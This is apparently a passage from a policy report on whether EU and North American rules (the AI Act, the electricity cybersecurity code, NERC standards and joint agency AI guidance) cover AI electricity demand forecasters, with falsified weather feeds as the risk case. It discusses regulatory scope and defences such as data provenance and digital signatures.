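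The duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure. The EU published that law on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one finished standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. The rest are still in development. The new date is fixed even if the standards are late again, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out.

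Systems already in use by then fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. Those that public authorities use have a separate deadline of August 2030. A company that installed a forecasting system in 2026 and only retrained it would probably not be covered by the Act.

Most demand forecasters would be exempt in any case. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines would apply the rules only to systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure and are used by companies that their governments have designated as critical entities. Software that only informs people or reduces costs does not qualify.

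The European Commission applies these conditions to three kinds of electricity forecast and classes none as high-risk:

- A program that forecasts demand to run the grid more efficiently is exempt because other systems handle the core safety functions.
- An assistant that predicts consumption and makes recommendations is exempt because it has no direct safety function.
- A program that forecasts grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes, under a person's supervision is exempt because it has no direct link to potential harm.

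The imbalance example is the hardest to defend. The Commission acknowledges that a malfunction could mislead companies inside and outside the grid operator, affect the grid's stability and lead to supply problems. The 2024 text of the Act also defines safety components to include those whose failure endangers people or property, so someone could argue that a forecasting system is one. The counterargument is that reserve capacity, operators and automatic relays can all help prevent a bad forecast from causing a blackout.

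According to Cuatrecasas, the draft makes clear that a system can be high-risk even if a person is involved, because only its intended purpose counts. ENISA's point that the model "only assists" therefore wouldn't by itself exempt a forecasting system from the high-risk category. It does support the claim that the system has no direct safety function.

The exemption also covers cases where nobody reviews the forecast. A company that runs a fleet of home batteries usually aims to save its customers money and may not be a designated critical entity, so it could fail both conditions no matter how many batteries it controls.

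A program that checks data could face stricter rules than the forecasting program it protects. The draft classes an AI system as high-risk if it looks for anomalies in grid data to monitor critical functions such as stability. A tool is exempt if it is used only for cybersecurity or if it finds anomalies for a person to check. A company that wanted to screen its weather and demand data automatically would have to describe the program's purpose carefully.

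These duties apply even less to a weather vendor, because it sells forecasts for many uses and does not intend them as a safety component of a grid. A power company could still write similar requirements into its contract with the vendor.

All of this could change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation ended in June, and Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described the guidance as a draft on 12 November. The Commission also says it may update the examples.

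### The EU electricity cybersecurity code

The EU's electricity cybersecurity code, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1366* (2024), is a better fit because it covers companies where a cyberattack could seriously affect electricity flows between countries. National authorities identify these companies and class them as high-impact or critical-impact. Grid operators and power producers can qualify. So can companies that manage storage or combine many small devices, which the AI Act would probably miss.

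A demand forecaster comes under the code if such a company needs it for one of its important processes. A grid operator's day-ahead forecast could well meet that test, because it affects how much power the country imports.

Weather vendors may also come under these rules. The covered companies must report their critical providers of information and communication technology (ICT) services to the authority, a duty that the European Commission's *Corrigendum to Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1366* (2026) mentions in passing. Roughly, a provider is critical if an important process depends on its service and a break-in there could cause a serious attack. A company's only weather feed might qualify, but one of three interchangeable feeds probably would not. It is unclear whether authorities will treat supplying weather data as an ICT service.

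The code allows risk assessments to leave out physical attacks. An assessment might therefore omit the heating of an airport thermometer, even though this would give the forecaster the same false temperature as changing the reading on a computer, which the assessment would cover.

Countries are implementing the code slowly. They had until 13 December 2024 to name a responsible authority, according to Enlit's *Europe's network code on cybersecurity published*. Portugal named one a year and a half late, as Observador's *Centro Nacional de Cibersegurança vai coordenar segurança digital de ligações elétricas* (2026) reported in June. Spain's regulator has only recently approved the common methods for assessing risks and classifying attacks, according to pv magazine's *Spain approves methodologies to strengthen electricity system cybersecurity* (2026).

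The code's advice on choosing suppliers is not binding, Enlit notes. Greece's regulator put one proposed set of recommendations out for consultation in September, covering communication equipment in substations, according to iEnergeia.gr's *Δημόσια Διαβούλευση της ΡΑΑΕΥ σχετικά με τις μη δεσμευτικές συστάσεις προμηθειών κυβερνοασφάλειας* (2026). Companies in the critical-impact class must hold a cybersecurity exercise every three years, and their critical service providers can take part. A falsified weather feed would be a suitable scenario and would test whether anyone could still forecast demand by the old methods.

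The EU's agency for energy regulators, ACER, will start collecting figures on cyber incidents in January 2027. iEnergeia.gr's *ACER* reports that participation is voluntary at first and open to companies that authorities have only provisionally identified. Participating companies will count the threats they detected in 2026, the attacks that significantly disrupted their operations, and the attacks that used unpatched software flaws. If a company mistook a falsified forecast for an ordinary bad one, the incident would not appear in any of these counts.

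### North American standards

NERC, which co-wrote the inquiry into Winter Storm Elliott, also writes mandatory cybersecurity standards for the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada. These standards concentrate on computers whose failure or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes. That test suits attacks on equipment, like those in Poland. Software that produces day-ahead forecasts usually doesn't meet it, because a false forecast does its damage many hours later, but software that adjusts power plants from minute to minute could.

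The rules on suppliers have the same limit. Grid companies must plan for security risks when they buy products and services for the more important covered systems, but the rules place this obligation on the companies, not the sellers. Another standard protects live data that control centres exchange with each other, but it doesn't protect weather feeds, which come from outside the control centres.

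Other NERC standards require operators to assess the next day's conditions using demand forecasts and to have a plan for that day, but they do not require operators to verify that the weather data behind the forecasts are genuine. Home batteries connect to local networks and also mostly fall outside these standards.

### Official guidance

In December 2025, security agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published joint principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies advise companies to understand the risks of AI before adopting it, keep people responsible for decisions, and ensure equipment can fall back to a safe state when the AI fails. The last recommendation is close to ENISA's argument about switching off a suspect model, but it also applies where software acts automatically.

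The guidance clearly covers a demand forecaster that directly controls batteries or generators; one that only informs planners is a borderline case. The principles address the companies that run the equipment, so a weather vendor would encounter them mainly through its customers' questions.

American agencies and their partners published earlier guidance on AI data security in May 2025 that bears more directly on the weather feed. It advises organisations to use reliable sources, record where their data came from and check digital signatures. A vendor creates a signature from the contents of a file and a secret key, which lets the power company detect any later change, even of a single digit. Signatures also protect the archive from which engineers train their models, whereas encryption protects a file only while it travels. Signatures offer no protection if the thermometer was wrong or if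 the attacker has stolen the vendor's key.
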